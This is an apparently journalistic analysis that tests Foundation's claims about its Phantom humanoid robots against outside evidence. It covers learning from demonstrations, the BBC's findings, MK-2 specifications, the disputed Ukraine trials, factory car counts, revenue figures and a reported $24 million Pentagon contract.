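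According to Antipov, Pathak said that the robot can learn some tasks from 60 demonstrations. InternetUA attributes a slightly weaker claim to the company, that 60 may be enough for a single operation, and contrasts this with programming every movement by hand. Neither report names an operation that a Phantom has learned this way.

The reports also describe Cortex II as learning by watching people, which may not mean teleoperation. When a person teleoperates the robot, the recording includes the exact commands that moved its joints. A video of a person lifting a crate contains no such commands, and the person's arms and hands differ from the robot's in length, strength and number of joints, so the software has to work out how the robot can get the same result. Learning a task from 60 videos would therefore be considerably more impressive than learning it from 60 teleoperated runs.

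Foundation has published little about how the software works. Pathak described two models to Asplund. A language model turns a request into a list of steps, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it on the table. An action model turns each step into movements. The company could adapt an open model, such as Meta's Llama, for the language model. Pathak said no good action model was available, so the company spent most of its effort on that one. Foundation has not said whether Cortex II keeps this design.

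Foundation may also have changed its approach to learning. An older page on its website, *PHYSICS ENGINEERED*, promotes deep variational Bayes filters. These compress sensor readings into a small set of numbers that describe the robot's situation, predict how the situation will change, and correct the prediction as new readings arrive. The page compares this method with imitation learning, whose adaptability it rates as "None" and whose assumptions it says include the need for human demonstrations. Cortex II learns from human demonstrations, so Foundation may have combined the two methods or changed its mind. The page contains no measured results, so an outsider cannot tell how well the older method worked.

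A buyer would need at least three more things from Foundation:

- A list of tasks, because folding a cloth is much harder to learn than moving a crate with handles.
- The success rate on each task, with the number of attempts and how far the objects and positions differed from the training data.
- The rate of human intervention, because a robot that finishes every job but needs help every two minutes does not save much labour.

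### What 60 demonstrations can establish

Other developers' results make Pathak's number believable for a simple task. The closest comparison is Hugging Face's SmolVLA (Shukor, Aubakirova, Capuano and colleagues, 2025), which has 450 million weights, about 100 million of them in the attached network that produces the movements. The researchers first trained it on about 23,000 recordings that users of low-cost robot arms had shared online.

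They then gave the model about 50 demonstrations of each of three tabletop tasks. For the pick-and-place task, they recorded ten demonstrations with a cube in each of five starting positions. The model scored 78% on average, with partial credit for completing part of a task. Without the shared recordings, it scored 52%. So the demonstrations accounted for only part of the result, and the same may be true of Cortex II, whose earlier training data Foundation has not described.

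SmolVLA did worse in new situations. In a separate test on another robot arm, it scored 90% when a small block started in familiar positions and 50% when the block started in new ones, with the same task and robot. On a building site, the crate, the ground and the light could all change at once.

Google DeepMind got similar results with a much larger model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports success rates above 70% on seven of eight short tasks after at most 100 demonstrations of each. For the hardest tasks, such as folding an origami fox, DeepMind collected 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations each.

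Sixty demonstrations of a 30-second task take half an hour of recording, which an operator could produce in a morning. They can teach a robot to repeat one operation under conditions much like those in the recordings, but they can't cover many variations. Three crate sizes, four positions and five kinds of lighting make 60 combinations, which leaves one demonstration for each. A good model can handle some variations that weren't recorded, but testing is the only way to find out which ones.

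The number also measures how much teaching the robot received, not how well it performed afterwards. Pathak's statement would be true whether a robot succeeded half the time or 95% of the time after 60 demonstrations. Even if a robot completed 60 test runs in a row without a failure, an engineer could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 consecutive successes.

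### Four levels of independence

A robot that has learned a task may still need a person to watch it. The table lists four levels of independence that videos and press releases often don't distinguish.

| Level | What a person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Directs each movement of the arms and hands | Copies those movements |
| Automatic balance under human direction | Chooses where the robot walks and what its hands do | Keeps the robot upright and coordinates its joints |
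| Autonomous tasks under supervision | Assigns a task, watches, and steps in after mistakes | Chooses the movements and completes the task |
| Unsupervised missions | Sets a goal in advance | Plans, acts and recovers from failures without help |

A single robot can move between these levels within a minute, for example when an operator takes over to free a stuck crate. Automatic balance is the easiest to mistake for a higher level. Agility Robotics uses a separate model to keep its humanoid, Digit, stable while it reaches and grasps. The company's *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains that this model takes directions from other levels of the control system. In principle, those directions can come from an AI model or a person with a joystick. A humanoid that walks smoothly and catches itself after a push may therefore still be unable to decide what to do next.

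Teleoperation is the Phantom's best-documented method of control. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall controlled an MK-1 with a virtual-reality headset at Foundation's headquarters. Such equipment usually tracks a person's head and hands but not the legs, so a Phantom that stands unsupported during teleoperation must also balance automatically.

There is less evidence that the robot can do tasks autonomously. Foundation has released no record of how often an operator steps in when an MK-1 works on its own. In July the robot failed to finish loading mortar shells within 15 minutes, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). The company's descriptions also vary with the customer. Pathak told Asplund that robots provide no value unless they are autonomous, but Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to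 the battlefield* (2025) reported the company's explanation that people would operate its military robots, which would not be autonomous. A factory may want autonomy to save wages, while an army may accept one operator per robot if the operator stays out of danger.

Nobody has published evidence of a Phantom completing an unsupervised mission. Antipov reports that field trials of the first model made Foundation's engineers pay particular attention to the robot's ability to stand up after a fall. A humanoid that cannot get up by itself needs a person nearby, however good its AI model is.

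The intervention rate matters so much to the business because it determines how many operators the robots need. By Pathak's arithmetic, a fully teleoperated robot that works around the clock needs three operators, one per shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 people. If each robot needed help only 5% of the time, 1,500 operators could in theory run the same fleet, though in practice the company would need more because several robots would sometimes get stuck at once. Foundation has not said where its robots fall between these two figures.

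### How other humanoids perform

Google DeepMind has published more specific results for its own software. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model on November 10. The accompanying trial tested Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. One model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The reported success rate was 96%.

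The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can choose its own movements for a useful factory job, so it counts as an autonomous task under supervision. It is weaker evidence of reliability because, as 凤凰网 notes, the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would be about 95% to 97%.

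If the 96% success rate is for single brackets, a container that needs ten of them would come out right only about 66% of the time (0.96^10), unless the robot noticed and fixed its mistakes. On an assembly line, a person would have to find the faulty containers.

Success rates vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's laboratory tests, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks.

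Google DeepMind's July results for Gemini Robotics 2 show how much a small change in a task can matter. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, the robot must line up the thread before turning it, and a small error in the angle is enough to ruin the attempt. With a different pair of hands, the robot picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. The floor result is more relevant to a robot that is supposed to carry supplies outdoors.

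Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology lags behind the market's expectations by "a decade or even more". The toolbox result suggests his estimate is too pessimistic for single tasks in a controlled setting, where a new model can raise the success rate from zero to a high level. The estimate is more plausible for a robot that must handle unfamiliar objects on rough ground. Google DeepMind's results are for other companies' robots, and Foundation has not published a comparable success rate for either of its models.

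## What the Phantom has been seen to do

Foundation has published no success rates, so the best evidence of what a Phantom can do comes from journalists who watched demonstrations of the MK-1 between 2025 and July 2026.

### From a headset to a gun rack

In 2025 Orrall, a video producer at the technology site CNET, put on a headset at Foundation's headquarters and teleoperated an MK-1. During the visit the robot punched, walked, danced and fell over. The dancing shows only that the arms could follow a person's gestures. Handling objects is harder because it takes more precision. An error of 5 centimetres would still leave a punch looking like a punch, but it would make the hand miss a crate's handle.

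Early that November, Foundation took an MK-1 to Newsweek's offices in New York for a private demonstration. *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) describes a robot of steel and plastic that can walk at nearly 4 miles an hour, a brisk pace for a person. The magazine's overall impression was that there is "still a ways to go", which can't be compared with a success rate for any task. That impression contrasts with the jobs Pathak was proposing at the time, which included refuelling aircraft and breaching barriers in combat zones.

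A reporter from TIME visited Foundation's headquarters on February 25, 2026. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) describes an MK-1 there holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle. Firing a gun is harder than holding one because a finger has to move separately while the rest of the hand keeps its grip, and the arm has to absorb the recoil. The MK-1 lacked the hand strength to fire a gun, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), which summarised the BBC's findings in June.

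### What the BBC found

The BBC published the most detailed outside account of the MK-1 in June 2026. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* summarises it. The robot handled children's blocks, walked, and kept its footing when someone pushed it.

Humanoid Guide names Cortex, the predecessor of Cortex II, as the system that controls the robot, but does not say whether the software or an operator moved the blocks. Foundation told the BBC that it trains part of Cortex on data from the robot's physical contact with objects, including these blocks, so that the software learns how the physical world behaves. Such data can be useful even when an operator controls the robot.

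The push is a test of automatic balance. Suppose someone shoves an 80 kg robot with a force of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg sack, for a fifth of a second. The robot starts to tip at 200 × 0.2 / 80 = 0.5 metres per second. Engineers often simplify a walking robot to a single weight on top of a leg. In that model, the robot can stop itself by putting a foot down at a distance d in the direction of the push:

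d = v × √(h / g)

Here v is the speed, h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is 0.95 metres above the floor, d is about 16 centimetres, or one short step. The robot can calculate d from its motion sensors without recognising anything in the room.

The BBC also found serious faults:

- The robot had no battery, so it needed a power cable.
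- It had no protection against dust or water.
- It could not get up after a fall.
- Its hands were too weak and clumsy for demanding work.

The cable and the falls would limit a military robot most, because it would have to stay close to a power supply and to people who can lift 80 kg.

Reports conflict about whether the MK-1 has a battery. InternetUA lists short battery life among its faults, which implies that it has one. Foundation may have fitted batteries to some units, or the article may describe the fault loosely. This affects the credibility of the claimed supply runs in Ukraine, because a robot powered by a cable could not have made them.

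The BBC also spoke to Robert Griffin, a roboticist who develops humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. He said that people see a human shape and assume human ability, but that such systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". He gave the example of a robot that has to jump through an unfamiliar window, land on uneven ground and start work at once inside a building it has never seen. He added that human soldiers can defeat AI systems by behaving unusually. According to Focal News, Griffin's institute is a research partner of Foundation's subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics, so he had no obvious reason to be unfair to the company.

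Dean Fankhauser of the advisory firm Robozaps said that commercial humanoids could barely pack goods in a warehouse, let alone open doors reliably or fight in complex terrain. Google DeepMind's factory trial in November has since weakened his claim about warehouse work, at least for one well-defined sorting job. His claim about doors and combat still applies to the Phantom, which nobody has reported seeing open a door.

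### The mortar demonstrations

Foundation demonstrated the MK-1 as a mortar loader in a June 2026 video from a Las Vegas range. During a visit in July, the robot tried the job again and had not finished after 15 minutes. Focal News does not explain the failure.

The task is hard for this robot because it has to grip a heavy, smooth object and line it up with the opening of a tube. That requires strength and dexterity, which the BBC had just found lacking, so weak hands are a likely explanation. If an operator was directing the arms, the problem was probably in the hands or the remote control, but if software was directing them, the AI model could have failed even with good hands. The robot was also very slow compared with a human crew, which loads several shells a minute.

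Focal News reports the failed attempt alongside an estimate by Giuseppe Loianno, who runs the Agile Robotics and Perception Lab at Berkeley, that the technology is a decade or more behind expectations. His estimate applies to the whole field, so it does not explain what went wrong in July. The attempt is still an example of the gap, since people who have seen the robot with a mortar may expect it to be able to load one.

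Scott Patterson served 11 years in the Marines and now heads a San Francisco startup that makes laundry robots. After watching a video of the mortar demonstration, he said that nobody needs a humanoid for this job: "You just make an auto turret." A more reliable Phantom would not answer this objection, because a machine built only to load one weapon needs no legs, fingers or balance and so has far fewer ways to fail.

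Pathak's general argument for humanoids, that they can use equipment made for people, is a partial answer. On this view, an army could keep its existing mortars and give the robot other work when it isn't needed for loading. That depends on the robot being good at several jobs, and it struggled with the one it attempted in July.

### The MK-2 as unveiled

Focal News wrote on November 14 that the MK-2 had not yet appeared in public. Foundation presented it four days later. The table compares the MK-1 with the MK-2, using the figures Foundation gave for the MK-2 at the launch or, where news reports of the launch don't give one, what it promised in June. The MK-1's load figure comes from NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*.

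| | MK-1 | MK-2, according to Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 9 in (175 cm) | About 6 ft (183 cm) |
| Weight | 176 lb (80 kg) | About 195 lb (88 kg) |
| Maximum load | 44 lb (20 kg) | 200 lb (91 kg) |
| Power | No battery in the robot the BBC saw | 4 to 6 hours per charge |
| Dust and water | No protection | IP67 |
| After a fall | Cannot get up | Promised in June to get up by itself |
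| Hands | Too weak for demanding work | Promised in June to be more capable |

No outsider has reported seeing any of these improvements in use. One report on the launch uses Foundation's own picture and repeats the company's figures. InternetUA writes that the new model "partly" solves the old one's problems.

The last two rows of the table deserve the most caution. In June, Foundation told the BBC that the MK-2 would recover from falls and have better hands, with wrists meant to help it fire weapons. Neither 이 nor InternetUA lists these as features of the robot Foundation unveiled. InternetUA mentions getting up after a fall only as a need that trials of the first model revealed.

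A load of 200 pounds would be four and a half times the old limit and slightly more than the robot's own weight. Pathak says the MK-2 is strong enough to pick up a human. That would suit casualty recovery, one of the jobs the company proposes, although an 80 kg soldier wearing 20 kg of equipment would exceed the limit.

How the robot holds the load matters as much as how heavy it is. Say it carries a crate whose centre is 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass. The centre of mass of the robot and crate together then moves forward by:

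(mass of crate × 40 cm) / (mass of robot + mass of crate)

For an MK-1 with a 20 kg crate, the result is 8 centimetres, which keeps the combined weight above the feet. For an MK-2 with a 91 kg crate, it is about 20 centimetres, which is probably beyond the toes, so the robot would tip over unless it leaned far back. It could carry the same weight much more easily on its back or shoulders. A buyer would therefore want to know where the robot carried the 200 pounds, whether it lifted the load from the ground by itself, and how far it walked.

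In June, Foundation was aiming for a battery life of about six hours per charge, which Griffin called "very impressive" if the company could deliver it. By November, the figure was four to six hours.

A rough calculation shows why a six-hour runtime is difficult. If the robot uses 500 watts on average, an assumed but plausible figure for a humanoid of this size, it needs 3 kilowatt-hours for six hours. A lithium-ion pack at 200 watt-hours per kilogram would then weigh 15 kg. The rest of the MK-2 would have to weigh 73 kg, less than the MK-1 without its battery, even though the new robot is taller and has stronger motors. Foundation could have saved some of that weight by changing materials, since Focal News describes the MK-2 as aluminium. The choice of processor has a smaller effect, because AMD's X100 at its nominal 55 watts would use 0.33 kilowatt-hours in six hours, about a ninth of the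 total.

Heavy work would shorten the runtime. If carrying crates raised the average power draw to 750 watts, the same battery would last four hours, so both ends of Foundation's range could be true of one robot.

**Dust and water.** In the IP67 rating, defined by the international standard IEC 60529, the 6 covers dust and the 7 covers water. A 7 requires the robot to withstand 30 minutes under water at a depth of up to 1 metre. The rating does not cover strong jets of water, which have their own numbers, so a robot could pass and still leak when hosed clean.

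A humanoid is harder to seal than a phone because it has dozens of moving joints. Each needs a seal that turns with it, and grit and repeated bending wear these seals out. According to 이, owners can replace a broken joint on the MK-2, which should make repairs quicker, but the new joint has to be as watertight as the old one. A test on a new robot cannot show how well it will keep out water after six months in a mine.

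**Falls.** When a robot hits the ground, its average deceleration, in multiples of gravity, is roughly the height of the fall divided by the distance over which it comes to rest. If the hip drops 80 centimetres and the padding and frame give way by 5 centimetres, the hip undergoes about 16G, slightly above the 12 to 15G that Politis gave as the MK-1's limit. Foundation's figure for the MK-2 is near 100G. If that figure describes falls, less than a centimetre of give would be enough, and the padding could be much thinner.

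If the robot survives, it still has to work out which way it is lying, get its arms and legs underneath it and push itself up, perhaps in mud or with a crate on top of it. A video of an MK-2 standing up from a gym mat would be the first evidence that it can do this, and a video of it standing up on rubble would be stronger evidence.

The redesign also had a commercial purpose. According to InternetUA, Pathak said that a simpler construction halved the cost of materials and parts. That would help Foundation reach its price targets, but a simpler design doesn't show that the robot breaks down less often.

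### What a staged demonstration can show

During the BBC's visit, an MK-1 took a push without falling over, which a sceptic could have wondered about beforehand. A single demonstration like this establishes that a robot can do something at least once, under the conditions on the day.

How often a robot succeeds is much harder to learn from a video, because the company can film many attempts and publish the best one. If the robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

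1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten recorded tries, and one that succeeds 95% of the time is almost certain to. A viewer who sees only a recording of a success can hardly tell the two robots apart.

Live attempts are more informative because the company cannot discard the bad ones. The 20% robot fails 80% of the time and the 95% robot fails 5% of the time, so a single failure multiplies the odds of the worse robot over the better one by 16. A buyer can therefore learn more about mortar loading from the July attempt than from the June video. It was still only one visit, and a loose connector might have caused the failure, though an army would have to deal with loose connectors too.

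Problems that take time to appear are also easy to miss in a short demonstration. Suppose a robot falls at random, on average once per hour of walking. Its chance of walking for t hours without a fall is e^(−t), which is about 85% for a ten-minute demonstration and about 2% for a four-hour shift, the low end of the MK-2's battery life. An MK-1 cannot get up, so its first fall would end the shift unless someone helped it.

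Finally, the company usually picks the room, the floor and the objects. Griffin's unfamiliar window is hard because nobody has prepared it for the robot. The US defence research agency DARPA made those choices itself for the 2015 final of its Robotics Challenge. It built the course, banned power cables and safety ropes, and deliberately made the radio link between robots and operators unreliable. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, which included driving a vehicle, opening a door and climbing stairs. Many fell over, and only three teams completed every task.

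Fankhauser told the BBC about a US Army contest for humanoids. If Foundation enters an MK-2, judges could watch it work under conditions the company did not choose.

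## Claims of use in Ukraine and in car factories

Foundation says its robots have done real work outside staged demonstrations. It says two MK-1 robots went to Ukraine in February 2026 to test supply runs and reconnaissance, and that MK-1 robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025. A journalist who travelled with the team and a Ukrainian defence body have contradicted the Ukraine claim. No carmaker has publicly confirmed the factory claim, and even if it is accurate, readers can learn little from it about what the robots did.

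### How the Ukraine claim spread

The claim became widely known through TIME magazine. According to UNITED24 Media's *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*, Foundation told TIME on March 10 that it had delivered the robots in February to assess their potential usefulness in combat. UNITED24 Media is backed by the Ukrainian government, but it attributed the account of the delivery to Foundation. Campbell's TIME article mentioned trials in Ukraine, though the MK-1 its reporter described seeing was in San Francisco.

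Other outlets soon described the trip differently. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* said that the robots went to conduct reconnaissance, and that this might be the first evaluation of a humanoid on the front lines of the war. Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* said they went for a demo of a supply transport scenario. In April, Semafor wrote that the company had begun tests in Ukraine. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* described the robots making supply pickups in combat zones.

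These versions describe very different events. A company could demonstrate a robot carrying supplies in a car park in Lviv, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, with its own engineers standing by. Reconnaissance at the front would mean sending the robot within range of Russian drones and artillery. The Next Web cautioned in its spring profile of the company that being tested in Ukraine is not the same as being deployed in combat, but it accepted that the robots had performed support tasks in a live conflict zone.

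By July, reporters were using the tests as background. The original headline of Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) called Foundation the "firm testing them in Ukraine". A line above the headline of ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) announced a test with the Ukrainian military. The Next Web's article on the AMD deal used the supposed trials as evidence of the company's rapid progress, saying it had gone from battlefield trials to procurement talks within months.

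When these reports give a source for the trip, they cite Foundation. The outlets that repeated the claim added no independent evidence for it.

### What Smith, Brave1 and LeBlanc said

On November 14, Focal News published three statements that undercut the claim. Craig Smith, a journalist who had accompanied the team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's organisation for developing defence technology, confirmed that no demos took place. In an email, LeBlanc denied meaning to suggest that "we'd actually delivered a demo".

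Smith's statement is the most damaging because he was on the trip. Focal News paraphrases him, and "they" could mean the team, the robots or both. If he meant only the people, someone could have shipped the robots on without them. That seems unlikely, because a Ukrainian unit would have had to operate, without the company's engineers, a robot that can't get up after a fall and that needed a power cable when the BBC saw it.

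Brave1's denial covers demos, and a Ukrainian brigade can test equipment without asking Brave1. But Brave1 exists partly to connect foreign companies with Ukrainian units that will test their products, so a startup bringing the first humanoids to the war would have had good reason to involve it. Brave1 also had little motive to hide a successful test, since Ukraine advertises itself as a place to try new weapons.

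LeBlanc conceded less in his email than Smith did in his statement, because he didn't say whether the robots entered Ukraine. But he made the admission while he was Foundation's president, before the company dismissed him on November 25 and he sued, so his later quarrel with Pathak can't explain it.

A demo is the least that Foundation could have done with the robots in Ukraine, since testing supply runs with soldiers would have meant demonstrating the robot. If there was no demo, the stronger claims, such as reconnaissance at the front, are very hard to believe. Most likely, Foundation took or sent two robots towards Ukraine and planned to show them there, but never did.

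Weaker evidence comes from September. *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov said he wanted humanoid-like robots on the battlefield within six months. Fedorov had helped to set up Brave1 as minister for digital transformation, so he was well placed to know of any earlier use. But his statement is also consistent with a brief trial of two robots that did not lead to further use.

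### Coverage after the contradiction

The original story continued to circulate. Three days after the Focal News article, Wilkins wrote that Foundation had sent two humanoids to the front lines, where they "reportedly performed reconnaissance duties". In a November 24 headline, InternetUA credited trials in Ukraine with improving the MK-2. According to the article, Foundation had handed over two MK-1 robots, and the trials had shown that the robot needed stronger joints, a longer operating time and the ability to get up after a fall.

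Those lessons don't show that the robots reached Ukraine, because engineers could have found the same faults in a workshop in San Francisco. InternetUA cites unnamed eyewitnesses on why these abilities would matter for supplying the front.

By December at least one outlet was making a weaker claim. Maxwell (2026), in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions*, wrote only that the company had "explored" deploying unarmed robots to Ukraine for reconnaissance. This is consistent with both Foundation's plans and the statements by Smith and Brave1.

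Foundation could easily prove the stronger claim if it were true. Two 80 kg robots can't cross into Ukraine by road or rail without customs papers. The company could publish those papers, a dated video from a recognisable place, or the name of a unit willing to confirm the test.

### The job in the car plant

The factory claim is older than the Ukraine claim and was more detailed at first. Early in 2025, Pathak told Asplund that the first robots would go to a carmaker in April and May. He said that year's fleets would be "a few robots" working mostly independently of each other.

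In theCUBE's *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025), an interview dated June 20, Pathak said that Foundation had three customers, one in car manufacturing and two in consumer goods, and that only the carmaker had robots in use. He kept all three names confidential.

He called the job "cladding", a word that carmakers use for the protective trim on the outside of a car. As he described it, the robot does the following:

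1. It picks up a part that comes down a conveyor belt.
2. It puts a label on the part.
3. It checks the part for defects and discards it if it fails.
4. It places a good part in a rack, which somebody later takes to final assembly.

This work is useful, and it is a sensible first job for a robot because the part always arrives on the same belt and only its timing and orientation vary. But the robot never touches a car itself. It prepares parts that people or other machines fit later, so "helped build" can describe work done in another part of the plant.

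The robot in the plant also differed from the one in the military videos. Pathak told theCUBE that the production model was a humanoid upper body on wheels. Foundation had since built a version with legs and planned to retire almost all the wheeled robots by the end of 2025. eWeek dates the unveiling of the Phantom MK-1 to October 2025. If the name covers only the robot with legs, it had about three months to work on 24,000 cars. If Foundation also counts the wheeled robots as MK-1s, the work on many of those cars may be no evidence of how well a Phantom walks.

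The goal was for the robot to work three six-hour shifts a day without an operator stepping in. "So far we've crossed about two hours," Pathak said, and he expected to reach full shifts within weeks. He did not say whether two hours was the average or the best run.

The difference is large. Suppose the robot needs help at random moments, on average once every two hours. Its chance of finishing a six-hour shift alone is then:

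e^(−6/2) ≈ 0.05

If the robot averaged two hours between interventions, it would get through one six-hour shift in 20 without help. Over three shifts a day, an operator would step in about nine times. To have an even chance of getting through a shift, the robot would have to average almost nine hours between interventions. If two hours was its longest run, its average was under two hours. Foundation has not said whether the robots reached the six-hour goal.

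### What 24,000 cars can mean

In July 2026, The Next Web reported the company's claims that MK-1 robots had helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025 and now ran five days a week for customers. The reporter called this "a level of uptime few humanoid makers can yet claim". But uptime is the share of scheduled time that a machine works, and "five days a week" does not specify the hours per day or the time lost to faults.

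The number of cars is even less informative. On an assembly line, every car passes every station, so a robot at any one station can take part in building all of them. The count depends on the speed of the line and the time the robot spends there:

cars = cars per hour × hours per day × days

On a slow line that finishes 20 cars an hour, a single robot that labels one trim part per car would label parts for 160 cars in an eight-hour shift. Working one shift a day, five days a week, it would reach 24,000 cars in 30 weeks, roughly the time between the June interview and the end of 2025.

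If each label takes 20 seconds, the robot worked for about 133 hours in those seven months. Assembling a car takes people about 20 hours, so the robot does about 1/3,600 of the labour on each car. On a line making one car a minute, it would label 24,000 cars in 50 eight-hour shifts.

Changing the illustration shows what the number leaves out:

- If ten robots each do a different job on the same cars, the total is still 24,000.
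- If a person corrects the robot on every tenth part, the total is still 24,000.
- If a worker puts a fresh label over each crooked one, the total is still 24,000, although the robot has saved hardly any labour.

The size of Foundation's fleet does not resolve the question. In June 2025 Pathak hoped to ship more than 100 robots that year. By December the plan was 40, according to Assembly's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025). Some robots must have stayed with the company for development and demonstrations. A single robot in a car plant could plausibly account for the claimed 24,000 cars, so the claim is poor evidence that many robots worked in one.

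A better measure would be how many parts the robots handled correctly per hour without help, which a factory manager could compare with a human worker's output.

### The $100 million in recurring revenue

Foundation also says it has $100 million in contracted annual recurring revenue, which is what it would collect in a year from signed leases and subscriptions if they all continued. The customers who signed may not have received or paid for a robot yet.

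At Foundation's industrial price of $100,000 per robot per year, the figure corresponds to 1,000 leased robots. Maxwell reports that a source inside the company told NBC Bay Area it built fewer than 200 in 2026. Adding the 40 planned for 2025 gives at most about 240, which would bring in about $24 million a year if customers leased all of them at full price.

At that price, at least three quarters of the $100 million depends on robots that Foundation has not yet built. Sales of the $300,000 defence model would not make up the difference, because a customer pays for a purchased robot only once. A maintenance contract could add recurring revenue, but Foundation has not described one.

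The figure could still be true. A carmaker could have signed a lease for several hundred robots on condition that the first few pass a trial, and some companies would count the whole lease as contracted. If the customer can cancel without penalty when the trial fails, the contract is closer to an expression of interest than to income. Foundation has not published how many customers are behind the figure, how long the leases last or under what conditions customers can cancel them. Its failure to pay staff on time in October suggests that little of the money had arrived by then.

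### A deployment with a named customer

Keeping a customer's name secret is common in manufacturing and doesn't mean the customer is imaginary, but it leaves outsiders with no customer to check the claim with. General Motors could deny Foundation's claims in 2024 because the fundraising material named the company.

Figure 02, a humanoid made by the California company Figure, is a useful comparison. BMW tested it at a plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and published the results in early 2026. Figure had released much the same numbers in November 2025.

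| | Foundation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Unnamed carmaker | BMW |
| Task | Labelling, checking and racking trim, as of June 2025 | Placing sheet-metal parts for welding |
| Cars | More than 24,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Parts handled | Not published | More than 90,000 |
| Running time | Not published | About 1,250 hours |
| Source of the results | Foundation | BMW and Figure |

The car counts look similar, but an outsider can check BMW's against its other numbers. For 30,000 cars, 90,000 parts works out to three per car, which matches the task Figure described. The 1,250 hours work out to 150 seconds of running time per car, a believable pace for one robot at one station.

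BMW said that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and that the project lasted about ten months. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 25 working weeks, so the robot ran full shifts for little more than half of the project. Figure's target was zero interventions per shift, but neither company published how often people stepped in. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid did one real job for months, but it doesn't show how much labour BMW saved.

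Knowing the customer's name had already helped outsiders correct an exaggeration. In April 2025, Fortune reported that BMW described one Figure robot working at a time, while Figure's chief executive had spoken of a fleet. Figure disputed the article, but readers could compare the two accounts.

Foundation could publish the same kind of data without naming its customer. The robots' logs should contain the hours they ran, the parts they handled and when an operator took control. Before signing a lease, a prospective customer could also ask to watch a full shift at the plant under a confidentiality agreement.

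## What contract records and court filings show

Federal agencies publish most of what they award, so contracts with the US government are easier to check than leases with an unnamed carmaker. In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that Foundation had won $24 million from the Pentagon. Reporters who later searched the federal records found no such award. They found small research contracts held by Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation owns, and a large one held by a Florida research institute that Foundation does not own.

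### The $24 million claim

On April 3, Semafor reported that Foundation had signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon. Pathak and Eric Trump discussed it on television on April 23, and Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described a contract for robots "designed to breach enemy sites". The OECD entry of the same date is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so it does not independently confirm the deal.

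Some outlets reported the figure more carefully. Hoodline's *Eric Trump’s Robot Army* (2026) attributed it to the company and described several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* also described the figure as a total of research contracts rather than a single purchase. WIRED asked Foundation for more information and called the claim "a bit fuzzy".

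In November, Focal News reported that federal spending records show no $24 million contract with Foundation. Boardwalk held four contracts worth a total of $3.22 million. The Pentagon normally releases its contract data after 90 days, so a new award from April should have been visible by then. The database excludes classified contracts, but a company would be unlikely to promote a classified contract on television.

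The large contract belongs to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit that employs Robert Griffin and is Boardwalk's research partner. According to USAspending, the government's spending database, the Office of Naval Research signed it on August 21, 2025, for a humanoid that can operate outdoors in cities. The contract's maximum value is $24,817,299, which the Navy would spend only if it used every option. It had obligated, or legally committed, $1,255,777, about 5% of the maximum.

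| Amount | Recipient | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| $24 million | Foundation, in news reports | A total with no published breakdown |
| $3.22 million | Boardwalk | Four contracts |
| $24.8 million | IHMC | The most the Navy could spend |
| $1.26 million | IHMC | What the Navy had committed |

The IHMC contract is the most likely source of the reported $24 million. It is the only known award of that size, and the link through Boardwalk would explain how Foundation's name became attached to it. However, the contract's $24.8 million rounds to $25 million, and the company spoke of three armed services, not just the Navy. The reported figure may instead be the sum of several contracts' maximum values, including part of IHMC's.

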